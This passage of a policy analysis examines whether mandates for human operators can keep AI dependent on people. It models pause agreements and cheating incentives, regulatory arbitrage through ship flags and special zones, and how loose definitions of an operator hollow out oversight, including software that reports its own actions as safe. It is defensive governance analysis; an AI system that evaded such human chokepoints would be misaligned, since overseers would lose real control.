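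Even if both countries comply, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause, because both keep adding chips and a secret programme that starts later runs faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. It drops below the critical window in month 18.9, which ends the agreement. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in responding brings the end forward to month 10.9.

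Even inside the window, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too and only 0.6 by waiting, even if both have signed an agreement. Inspections make cooperation possible, but each country still has to expect the other to cooperate.

Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the countries are equal in capability as well, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so how long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If it takes only 6 months' worth, the agreement can't start at Gan's baseline cost of inspections.

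Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules can raise the risk for the world. One rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but when a rival is also racing, it raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to bring a second set of systems to a similar level. Limiting research to a small share of computing power from the beginning, and spending more on safety, results in a much lower chance of 41%.

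The exact dates deserve little weight, since Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The assumption that a country loses its position once a rival overtakes it is also doubtful. In the simulation, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats falls behind for a while but still finishes first, so overtaking matters only if the follower can turn its brief lead into a lasting advantage.

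When Gan replaces the milder risks in the payoffs with those from the simulation, the leader fears a race so much that it would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and no amount of inspection can deter the follower. Fear of the shared danger gives countries a reason to sign, but too much of it makes them unwilling to retaliate. The leader's threat to retaliate becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

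### Staffing is different from training

A limit on staffing would change several of these quantities. Cheating would probably take longer to give a country an advantage. A country that automated its ports would save wages and move more cargo, but its rivals could catch up over the following years. Chip plants, robot factories and power stations are more worrying, because their output can be used to build more such facilities. A country that automated all of them might pull further ahead every year.

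The response would be slower too. A laboratory that has paused its research can restart it fairly quickly, whereas a country that has relied on crane drivers for a decade would need new equipment first. It could keep that equipment in storage, but its rival would then have to worry about how quickly the country could start using it.

A staffing agreement also becomes less safe over time, because robots keep improving. Suppose that today a cheater needs 36 months to gain a lasting advantage, and that its rival needs 6 months to notice and 24 to respond. The rival's response is ready in month 30, so the agreement is safe. Once anyone can buy capable robots off the shelf, the cheater might need only 8 months and the rival might need only 3 to respond. But noticing still takes 6 months, so the response is ready in month 9, a month too late. Better robots speed up both countries' factories but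 do little to speed up the work of inspectors or parliaments. A treaty could stay safe for longer by limiting the machines as well as the staffing.

If one large country automated the entire supply chain for AI, it could end AI's dependence on people everywhere. Staffing rules in other countries would then protect very little, and those countries would have almost no reason to keep paying for them. But if a country automates only its ports, AI still depends on people for chips and electricity, so the others have time to negotiate.

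### Which countries leave first

No country has joined an agreement like this, so there is no record of who leaves. The games do give some predictions.

A follower has more reason to cheat than a leader, because the agreement keeps it in second place. In Gan's example, each country would end up with half of the control over AI in an open race. If the leader could expect 55%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would be sustainable only until month 10.8, instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it would be sustainable only until month 2.9. But to break a staffing rule, the follower also needs machines. If it has to import robots from the leader, it can't leave the agreement on its own, and the leader is more likely to leave first.

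The follower may also doubt that the leader will keep its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. US behaviour today is weak evidence of what the country would do with far more power, and its leaders and their aims may change. A follower with these doubts might leave the limit early rather than depend on a promise. However, Patell and Guest argue that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would get one.

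Small countries have more reason to leave than large ones. Suppose a country has one-twentieth of the industrial capacity of those in the table and creates danger in proportion. Where a large country would create a danger of 6, the small one would create only 0.3. If its gain is still 4 relative to its own size, it has a net gain of 3.7 from automating alone. It can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma under an agreement that is a stag hunt for the large countries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes this free-riding, in which countries benefit from others' restrictions on dangerous AI but prefer to keep their own advantages. Losing one small country may be tolerable if it doesn't make anything essential to AI, but Taiwan, which is also small, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

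Exporters have more at stake than countries that produce for themselves, so they are likely to leave first unless their customers would penalise them for leaving. A port that handles transit cargo can lose it to a neighbour that automates, whereas a national grid that sells electricity only to its own citizens has no such rival. The same reasoning suggests that a single country would abandon the limit at its container terminals well before it did so at its power stations.

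Scarce labour also gives a country more reason to abandon the limit. If it can't find enough crane operators, the rule reduces its output, on top of the wages it has to pay. If workers are plentiful and wages are low, automation saves less and puts more people out of work, so the government has reasons of its own to keep the limit.

Singapore, a small trading state that relies heavily on foreign workers, meets several of the conditions for leaving early. India has a large domestic market and plentiful labour, and would probably be among the last to leave. These pressures conflict in China, whose size gives it a strong reason to stay, but whose huge export sector and shrinking working-age population give it reasons to leave. Its departure would probably end the agreement.

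### Whether cheating is irresistible

Grey and Segerie include a story, adapted from work by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which governments recognise the danger of automation and agree to limit it. Any nation that cheats gains a decisive economic advantage, and its automated industries capture world markets. The agreements collapse because "the incentives for defection are overwhelming."

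The story is a scenario and offers no evidence that real agreements would fail this way. It also leaves out how rivals would respond to cheating. A country can't capture world markets in secret, so its rivals would notice long before it had finished, and they could automate as well or close their markets to its goods. Cheating is irresistible in the story because rivals do neither, even as their economies shrink.

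Elsewhere, Grey and Segerie point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They attribute its success to a clear scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries. A staffing agreement would lack the consensus, at least today. It would also grow more expensive to keep, because keeping people in control costs more as the machines improve, whereas substitutes for the banned chemicals became cheaper with time.

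Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments that drop their safety rules don't get the lasting technological lead, faster innovation or greater security they expect. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a lead gained by weakening rules can disappear quickly. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. A country that races without safeguards also helps spread dangerous capabilities to its adversaries and may deploy systems that nobody can control.

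The point about security would not stop a government from cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone already agrees that mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint. The claim that leads don't last is more useful, because a cheater can expect to gain less from a short lead. But it partly conflicts with Gan's result. If technology spreads so quickly that rivals are nearly equal, they also have less time to respond to a secret advance. Which effect matters more depends on whether a country could do something irreversible with a lead of a few months.

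Abiri's evidence is mostly about software, which spreads much faster than factories. A rival can copy an idea from a published model within weeks, but can't copy an automated chip plant that way. The argument about innovation also applies poorly to staffing mandates. Abiri cites a review that found environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But companies can often meet a pollution limit with a better process, whereas a staffing mandate forbids the cheaper process.

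Large countries seem able to resist cheating on a shared limit for their ports and railways, because the gains come slowly and rivals would have time to notice. Cheating is more likely to be irresistible for small exporters, and for any country that could automate the production of chips, robots and power together.

Governments' beliefs about these gains may matter more than their true size. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing the AI race to China, but it never became law. Abiri thinks such proposals persist because companies want less oversight and politicians want a simple story. A government that accepts the story may leave an agreement even when leaving would make it worse off.

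## Moving automated industry to permissive jurisdictions

A company can also avoid a human-operation mandate by moving the work to a country without one. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, moving or restructuring an activity so that a weaker rule applies. The move is legal, and the country that loses the work may relax its own rule to keep other companies from leaving.

### When moving pays

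Businesses start to relocate when a rule raises their costs in one country and another country offers to host them without it. The host can profit even from very low fees because it had none of this business before. Liberia has the world's largest ship registry, and allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) puts its maritime revenue at about $30 million for 2026. That is less than ten cents per gross ton (a measure of ship size) on the register, but it matters to the Liberian budget.

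The company compares what it would save with what the move would cost. Suppose that escaping the rule saves s a year, that working from the new location adds costs of d a year, and that the advantage lasts T years. If the move itself costs M, then ignoring interest it pays when

(s − d) × T > M

Suppose a port that specialises in transshipment, the transfer of containers from one ship to another, could save $10 million a year in wages by moving to a new terminal across the border. The new site is further from the main shipping route, so the port would have to charge less and would lose $3 million a year. The move costs $60 million. If the owner expects the neighbour to stay permissive for 20 years, the port would save $140 million before the cost of moving, so it moves. (Discounting at 8% a year reduces this to about $69 million, which is still enough.) If the owner expects the neighbour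 to adopt the same rule in five years, the saving is only $35 million and the port stays. A treaty that will probably cover the neighbour one day can therefore keep the port at home even before the treaty takes effect.

Moving costs much less when the port needs new equipment anyway. If replacing worn-out cranes at home would cost $40 million, moving costs only $20 million more, and even five years of savings would justify it. A country can lose an industry this way without many closures, because companies keep their old sites running and build new ones elsewhere.

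A company can sometimes weaken regulation just by threatening to leave. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Abiri treats this warning as part of a wider industry case against even modest safety rules. Governments have trouble judging such threats because only the company knows how much moving would cost it.

### What can move

The table ranks infrastructure from the least to the most mobile.

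| Infrastructure | What holds it in place |
|---|---|
| Water systems, railways, power grids | Pipes, tracks and lines have to reach their users |
| Chip plants | Specialised suppliers, experienced engineers, very expensive buildings |
| Other factories | Suppliers, transport costs, tariffs |
| Data centres | Electricity, cooling, network connections, laws on where data and chips may go |
| Container transshipment | Deep water near a main shipping route |
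| Ship registration | Almost nothing |

Chip manufacturing takes years to move to another country, even when governments help pay for it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with billions of dollars in American subsidies. Data centre construction can shift faster. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and resumed in 2022 with strict conditions. Developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, which grew from almost no data centres to one of the largest clusters in Southeast Asia within about five years.

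Singapore had already lost transshipment business to the same neighbour. In 2000 the shipping line Maersk moved its regional hub from Singapore to Tanjung Pelepas, a new port in Johor, and took a 30% stake in the port. Another large line, Evergreen, followed in 2002, and Singapore's port operator cut its charges. These moves show that little ties transshipment cargo to one port, although neither line was escaping a staffing rule.

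Power grids can't move, but a mandate that keeps people in charge of one country's power stations still gives them only limited control over AI. An AI company can build its next data centre in another country and draw electricity from stations that the mandate doesn't cover. Chip plants are a better place for a mandate, since there are few of them and a new one takes years to build.

### Ships that change country on paper

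Shipping has the longest record of owners moving to escape labour rules. A ship's flag state is the country that registers it, and that country's law governs the crew. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other connection to the country, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience.

Hakai Magazine's *How the Shipping Industry Sails through Legal Loopholes* traces the practice of registering ships abroad to a 1915 American law that limited seafarers' hours and guaranteed their wages. Within a few years, Panama and Honduras were offering their flags to foreign owners. Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State* describes American passenger ships switching to the Panamanian flag in the 1920s to avoid Prohibition, then "explosive growth" in American ships under the Panamanian and Liberian flags in the 1950s. Greek and Norwegian owners also registered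 ships there.

According to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*, open registries held 5% of the world's tonnage in 1950, 25% in 1980 and 72% in 2021. Counts vary by definition, and ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* (2025) includes only the ten largest open flags. Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 44% of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The largest shipowners are in Greece, China and Japan.

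The savings come mostly from wages. The U.S. Maritime Administration's *Comparison of U.S. and Foreign-Flag Operating Costs* (2011) found that crew costs in 2010 averaged $13,655 a day for American-flagged ships in foreign trade, against $2,590 for foreign-flagged ships. The total difference in operating costs was about $4.6 million per ship per year, and crew costs made up nearly nine-tenths of it. A ship that changes its flag can keep the same routes and customers, so d is close to zero, and M is mostly paperwork.

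American owners responded as the inequality predicts. At the end of 2010, about 110 ships in foreign trade flew the American flag, while Americans owned more than 540 registered abroad. Sixty of the American-flagged ships belonged to a federal programme that pays owners to keep ships available for national defence. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that the extra cost of flying the American flag had risen to between $6.2 and $6.5 million per ship a year, and that Congress had raised the annual payment from $3.5 million to $4.99 million per ship. At that rate, 60 ships cost the government about $300 million a year. A government could also pay to keep ports or data centres in the country, but the cost would grow as machines improved.

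These owners moved to hire cheaper workers, but their crews stayed about the same size. Container ships that called at American ports in 2010 had an average crew of 22.4 under foreign flags and 22.0 under the American flag. The ships still needed crews, so the growth of open registries didn't remove the human chokepoint. It may even have weakened the case for automation, because an owner who has already switched to a foreign crew can save only about $950,000 a year by eliminating it, less than a quarter of what the switch saved. A human-operation mandate might therefore survive longer in countries where labour is cheap. A rule that lets companies hire from anywhere would also be under less pressure than one that reserves the jobs for citizens.

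In *Flag states and safety*, Alderton and Winchester (2002) compared casualty rates from 1997 to 1999 and found higher rates under open registries, or flags of convenience, than under national flags or the "international" registers described below. Rates varied widely among flags of convenience, and the newer, faster-growing registries seemed most likely to do badly. In *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, Vuillemey concludes from tests on company data that avoiding regulation and liability is a dominant motive for using these flags. Many owners also put each ship in its own subsidiary, which leaves few assets for an accident victim to claim.

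Port inspections have closed part of this gap. A country can inspect any foreign ship that enters its ports and detain a dangerous one. A detained ship earns nothing, so a badly run flag adds to the yearly cost d. The Paris MoU, an agreement under which mostly European countries coordinate their inspections, ranks flags by how often their ships are detained. Based on the counts in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 1.3% of inspections of Norwegian-flagged ships between 2023 and 2025 led to detention, compared with 3.2% for the Marshall Islands, 4.4% for Liberia and 5.9% for Panama. All four are on the "white list" of better-performing flags. The figure for Cameroon, which is on the blacklist, was 32%. Inspectors more often check ships they consider risky, so these numbers don't describe the average ship.

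Seafarers' Rights International notes that ships expelled from reputable registries have had plenty of others to choose from, and some now sail without a genuine registration. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports growing numbers of ships with fraudulent registrations and a rise in the overall detention rate from 3.81% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025. Inspections have also done little to narrow the wage gap, because port states enforce international minimum standards and don't require a Liberian-flagged ship to pay Norwegian wages. In *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre asks whether open registration causes a race to the bottom and finds that standards have ended up nearer the middle.

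Meanwhile, the countries that lost ships relaxed their own rules. Norway, Denmark and Germany set up "international" registers in the late 1980s, which kept the national flag but let owners hire foreign crews on cheaper terms. According to ISL, the three largest European registers are now Madeira's, Denmark's international one and the Isle of Man's, all of which compete for ships that might otherwise use an open flag. European owners control about 36% of the world fleet, but only 16% sails under European flags. The concessions kept some ships and maritime expertise in Europe but sacrificed many of the jobs that the old rules had protected.

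Registrations can leave a permissive country just as easily. Panama's fleet shrank by 15% between the end of 2025 and September 2026. After a Panamanian court annulled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports at the canal, China began inspecting far more Panamanian ships. The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* (2026) reports a US commission's estimate that inspections rose from about 21 a month to 140 in May, and that more than 230 ships left the registry in April and May because of them. China denied retaliating and blamed accidents involving Panamanian ships. Panama had also stopped accepting older tankers and bulk carriers, so the inspections were probably not the only cause of the decline. But if one country with busy ports can drive ships from a registry over a political dispute, a group of them could do the same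 to a registry that allowed ships to sail without crews.

### Environmental and labour rules

Economists have studied relocation most closely in pollution control. The "pollution haven" hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to countries with weaker ones. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, followed 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. The industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the 20 industries hit hardest, the increase that Levinson and Taylor attribute to regulation was more than half of the total growth in trade.

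In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna studied American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules in counties with dirty air, so some companies faced much more regulation than others. Hanna found that the law led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. The most heavily regulated companies did not expand disproportionately in developing countries, which suggests they weren't simply looking for the weakest rules.

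The effect can be large when one process bears most of the cost. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, 2022) found that lead levels fell sharply near the American plants while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Mexican recyclers increased production, and newborns' health worsened within two miles of their plants compared with areas slightly further away.

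The OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, which covers a decade of the organisation's research, finds that environmental policies have had relatively small effects on employment, investment and trade across whole economies, with losses concentrated in the least productive companies in polluting sectors. One likely reason is that pollution control usually costs a manufacturer around 1% of its revenue or less, which rarely justifies building a new factory abroad.

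Evidence on labour rules is more mixed. Thomas Holmes (1998), in *The Effect of State Policies on the Location of Manufacturing*, compared counties on either side of American state borders, where climate and access to markets are similar. Manufacturing's share of employment was about a third higher on the side with a right-to-work law, which forbids contracts that make workers pay union fees. Holmes used these laws as a sign of generally pro-business policy, so the difference can't be credited to union rules alone. David Kucera (2002), in *Core Labour Standards and Foreign Direct Investment*, compared countries and found no solid evidence that investors prefer those with weaker workers' rights. A company that moves abroad may lose the suppliers and customers it would keep if it moved a few miles across a state border.

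A rule requiring human operators costs more to follow as machines improve. Its cost could at first resemble that of a pollution rule and later that of registering a ship in the United States, which made the ship 2.7 times as expensive to run. The reassuring studies of environmental rules therefore apply better to the first years of a mandate than to later ones.

### When large markets export their rules

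Strict rules sometimes spread instead of driving business away. David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), because other states and eventually the federal government adopted California's strict limits on car exhaust. Anu Bradford describes a similar pattern for the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A company must meet a large market's strict standards to sell there, and often finds it cheaper to meet them everywhere than to make two versions.

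This works well for products but badly for how a company runs its sites. A crane manufacturer might fit manual controls to every crane if European ports had to have them. But a port operator can keep drivers in Rotterdam and do without them in Morocco, since no one can tell from a container who moved it. Rules on equipment would therefore spread more easily than rules on staffing, though a port that never uses its manual controls would gain little from having them.

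Ships are an exception because they have to visit the strict market themselves. If the large ports refused ships without crews, an owner would need a crew for any route that included one of those ports. American law already gives the Federal Maritime Commission powers over foreign shipping, including charges of up to $1 million a voyage. In May 2025, the commission opened an investigation of lax flag rules. Global Financial Integrity, a research group that studies illicit finance, describes the investigation as a revival of powers little used since the 1990s.

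A large market can also write its law so that moving doesn't help. The European Union charges ships for carbon emissions, and a container ship could otherwise cut its bill by stopping at a port just outside the union, so that only the short last leg counted. The law disregards such stops at listed transshipment ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco and East Port Said in Egypt. A staffing mandate could use a similar list to cover ports that take over a neighbour's cargo, though it would need a border charge or refusal of entry to enforce it.

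### Zones for robots and data centres

Uber has already moved self-driving cars to another state over a minor rule. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of 16 of its test cars because the company had refused to get a permit for them. Uber took the cars to Arizona, whose governor had publicly invited the company. In March 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe while its safety driver was watching a video, and Arizona suspended the tests.

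Several places now deliberately offer such companies lighter rules. Since 2022, Shenzhen has allowed cars with no driver in areas the city designates. Abu Dhabi has a development zone for autonomous vehicles at Masdar City, and in November 2025 the Chinese company WeRide and Uber began a commercial service in the emirate using cars with nobody at the wheel. South Korea has created "regulation-free" zones where companies can test products that national rules forbid. The one in Daegu, designated in 2020, covers robot arms that work while their base is moving.

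Zones for AI facilities mostly offer land, electricity and quick permits. Britain named Culham, in Oxfordshire, as its first AI Growth Zone in January 2025, promising faster planning decisions and better access to power. The same month, Malaysia and Singapore agreed on a special economic zone in Johor, where qualifying companies, including some in the AI supply chain, can pay 5% corporate tax. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for proposed data centres and new power plants.

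Few permissive jurisdictions advertise freedom from staffing rules for factories or data centres, probably because few such rules exist. The law usually requires a car to have a driver, but a factory owner can often remove the workers without permission. Xiaomi didn't need a special zone to open a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can run around the clock with the lights off. The current lack of havens for unstaffed factories is therefore weak evidence that none would appear if governments required human staffing.

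Other plans would go further but were still proposals in 2025. Donald Trump proposed new "freedom cities" on federal land in 2023, and a coalition of investors and zone developers later lobbied for cities with lighter regulation of industries such as nuclear power. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, under which AI companies could apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. The following month, Britain asked for comments on an "AI Growth Lab" that would relax particular rules for supervised trials.

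Investors must also consider how long a zone's privileges will last. Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies choose which country's regulations to follow. Honduras repealed the law behind it in 2022, and in 2024 the country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional. Próspera has kept operating while its developer seeks billions of dollars in compensation. The owner of a small robotics workshop might accept that risk, but investors in a chip plant that needs a decade or more to repay its cost probably would not.

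## Who counts as a human operator

A company that can't leave a country with a strict mandate may still get around it through its choice of operator. The law has to define who qualifies as an operator, and owners will look for the cheapest arrangement that fits the definition. If the definition is loose, they can hire someone who is an operator in name only, and the port or power station will run much as it would with nobody there.

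### Five things to define

A definition of a human operator has to specify where the person is, how many machines they oversee, what they can see, whether they can stop the system, and whether it can proceed without them. The earlier example of the automated port crane shows what an owner can do when the law leaves one of these out.

If the law doesn't say where the operator must be, the operator can work from another country. The port then depends on a data link, and anyone who controls the link can cut the operator off or send false pictures. The government can't easily inspect a control room abroad or protect its staff from coercion, and the staff can't walk over to a crane and disconnect it.

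If a rule requiring human operators doesn't limit each operator's workload, one person can oversee every crane in a port. The dockworkers' ban on machinery "devoid of human interaction" sets no such limit.

An operator also needs information that doesn't come only from the machine. Otherwise the software that planned the next lift might also write the on-screen message that the lift is safe, and a person who approves it based on that message has checked nothing. Cameras help only if the software can't alter their pictures.

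If the definition of a human operator leaves out the power to stop the crane, a port can hire people who can only watch. It could also install a stop button that merely sends a request to the crane's software. Operators need the authority to stop a crane as much as the technical means, since few will do so if they expect to lose their jobs for it.

Finally, the law has to bar the crane from moving until its operator gives the go-ahead. Otherwise, the operator is not a human chokepoint, even with a clear view and a working stop button.

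### Attention per machine

Workload is the easiest of the five to put into numbers. Suppose each crane makes 30 lifts an hour and the operator has to approve every lift. An operator with N cranes has 120/N seconds per lift. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, one operator can handle at most six cranes. With a seventh, either the cranes wait or the operator rushes the checks, and the owner will prefer rushed checks.

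Under a veto rule, the cranes move unless the operator objects. Suppose the operator looks at each of N cranes in turn for 10 seconds, and a fault becomes dangerous one minute after it appears. A full round takes 10N seconds. The operator will look at the faulty crane in time if the fault appears while the operator is looking at that crane or in the minute before. These periods total 70 seconds of each round, so with more than seven cranes, the chance of looking in time is 7/N.

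| Cranes per operator | Seconds to approve each lift | Chance of looking at a faulty crane in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100% |
| 6 | 20 | 100% |
| 10 | 12 | 70% |
| 30 | 4 | 23% |
| 60 | 2 | 12% |

These figures overstate what an operator can do, because they assume that the operator never takes a break, notices every fault in view, and faces only one fault at a time.

### A ship's master on land

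A ship's master is the officer in overall command, who traditionally commands from the bridge. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that the master retains overall responsibility at all times, "even if not on board the ship". The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

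*The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, by the legal scholar Neves da Luz, gives the fullest account of the code's terms. Under the code, the master may work on the ship or in a remote operations centre, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment and each has time to learn the situation before taking over. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time" and enough information to understand what the ship is doing, and should be able to verify and override its decisions. The override for navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.

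These provisions are strong on giving operators information and letting them stop the system. They are weaker on workload, because one centre may serve several ships. Under the code, such a centre should sort its alerts by ship, but this doesn't limit how many alerts one person receives. The code also doesn't make the voyage depend on human action. The IMO counts a ship as autonomous if its technology can control actions without human intervention, so a ship could complete an entire voyage without its master doing anything.

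The rule about the master's location may also have a perverse effect, because an owner who wants a master on land has to take everyone else off the ship too, including the engineers who might have repaired it at sea.

Neves da Luz warns of a "capability gap", in which the master is responsible for the ship but lacks the information, time or authority to command it. For example, a master must help people in danger at sea, but a master on land can't do that unless the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew. Neves da Luz wants the trials of the code to cover lost connections, competing alerts from several ships and failed attempts to override the system, because voyages without accidents show little about whether the master could have intervened.

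Friedman (2026), another law-of-the-sea scholar, raises a more basic doubt in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which was based on an advanced draft of the code. The draft defined autonomous ships as ones that systems can control without human help, yet required human oversight of them. It also called for a minimum crew on board, which makes it questionable whether a ship could be completely autonomous in practice. It left unclear whether a remote operations centre needs people at all, or whether the computers on land and at sea could communicate with each other without them.

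National authorities will decide much of this when they approve individual ships. The open registries described earlier compete for owners' business, so some of them will probably interpret the code leniently.

### Reactors that don't count on people

American nuclear regulators have loosened the definition of an operator, and their reason is hard to criticize on safety grounds. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors of any type, which it presented as the first new licensing framework for reactors in decades (NRC, 2026).

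*NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes a new category of plant called the "self-reliant-mitigation" facility. The owner must show that the plant would meet the safety criteria in an accident without relying on human action. A reactor might do this by shutting itself down and shedding its heat without pumps. At these plants, "generally licensed" operators replace operators licensed individually by the NRC. A general licence comes from the regulation itself and covers anyone who meets its conditions. The owner also has flexibility over the number, type and location of staff, which could allow remote operation.

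Perkins Coie expects this to reduce operating costs, particularly for small reactors in remote places or next to the customers they supply. Data centres are likely customers. An AI company could therefore get its electricity from a plant with very few people on site, the kind of arrangement a mandate to keep AI dependent on people would be meant to prevent.

The NRC regulates safety, so it has little reason to require operators if they do nothing to make an accident less harmful. But a plant that can survive an accident without people still needs them for repairs and fuel, so it can't run without them for years. Part 53 weakens the chokepoint in the control room but leaves those in maintenance and fuel supply mostly intact.

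### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of the people who help its cars are based in the Philippines. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) quotes its testimony that these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Waymo was describing remote assistance, in which a person advises the machine but the machine stays in control, unlike teleoperation, in which a person controls the machine directly from a distance.

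Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that month to ask about their remote staff, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Half of Waymo's remote assistants were overseas, and they needed a local driving licence but not an American one. No other company used overseas staff. One-way connection delays averaged 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American staff and 250 for its overseas staff. Averages at other companies ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. Research has suggested that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. Tesla's staff can also take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

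All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, which makes it very hard to judge how much the cars depend on people. Several companies said that a car that can't reach its remote staff in time will usually pull over and wait. For those cars the remote worker is a chokepoint, even though the companies don't regard that person as a driver. The chokepoint matters much less if a car needs help once a month than if it needs help every hour.

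The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information and the car failed to catch the error.

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars at once. Emergency workers who called for help waited up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. Cortese, a California state senator, has said remote staff are responsible for "dozens of vehicles at a time". A workload that is manageable on an ordinary day can become unmanageable when one fault affects the whole fleet. If one person covers 40 cars and needs two minutes to get each moving, the last car waits 80 minutes,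 compared with six minutes if that person covers three.

### How California's staffing ratio disappeared

Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally required at least one remote worker for every three driverless taxis. All remote staff, whether they drove or advised, had to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. The March version set a $5,000 penalty for each violation of these rules.

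The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on remote drivers and remote assistants, even though their jobs are very different. The ratio would also have been expensive. If a remote worker costs $30 an hour, having one for every three cars adds $10 to the hourly cost of running each car, while having one for every 40 adds 75 cents.

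By July, the bill no longer included the ratio. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance noted in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) that the bill still defined a type of passenger vehicle it no longer mentioned elsewhere, apparently a leftover from earlier versions. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2028.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires only "remote drivers" to be in the United States and hold a suitable licence. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. Someone who gives the car information, advice or a new goal is a "remote assistant" and can work anywhere. Waymo's staff in the Philippines can therefore keep working if they only advise the cars, whereas Tesla's staff would probably count as drivers when they take the controls. The law's preamble declares that people "providing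 remote input" must also be in the United States for safety, but the binding section on location does not include them.

The law keeps some useful duties. A company must have enough remote staff to respond immediately when a car or an emergency worker needs help. It may owe up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician. These rules regulate how quickly help arrives. A company that automated the help line's routine work would have less need for the people who staff it.

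### Other laws on human oversight

California legislators also considered a real approval rule, SB 833, for state agencies that use AI to run or manage critical infrastructure. According to GovBuddy's *SB 833*, the last version required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out. But if the agency's oversight staff found this "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation, the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. The faster the AI worked, the easier it would be to show that monitoring and approval were disruptive. An agency could also meet the staffing requirement by designating one employee. An Assembly committee held the bill in August 2026, and it went no further.

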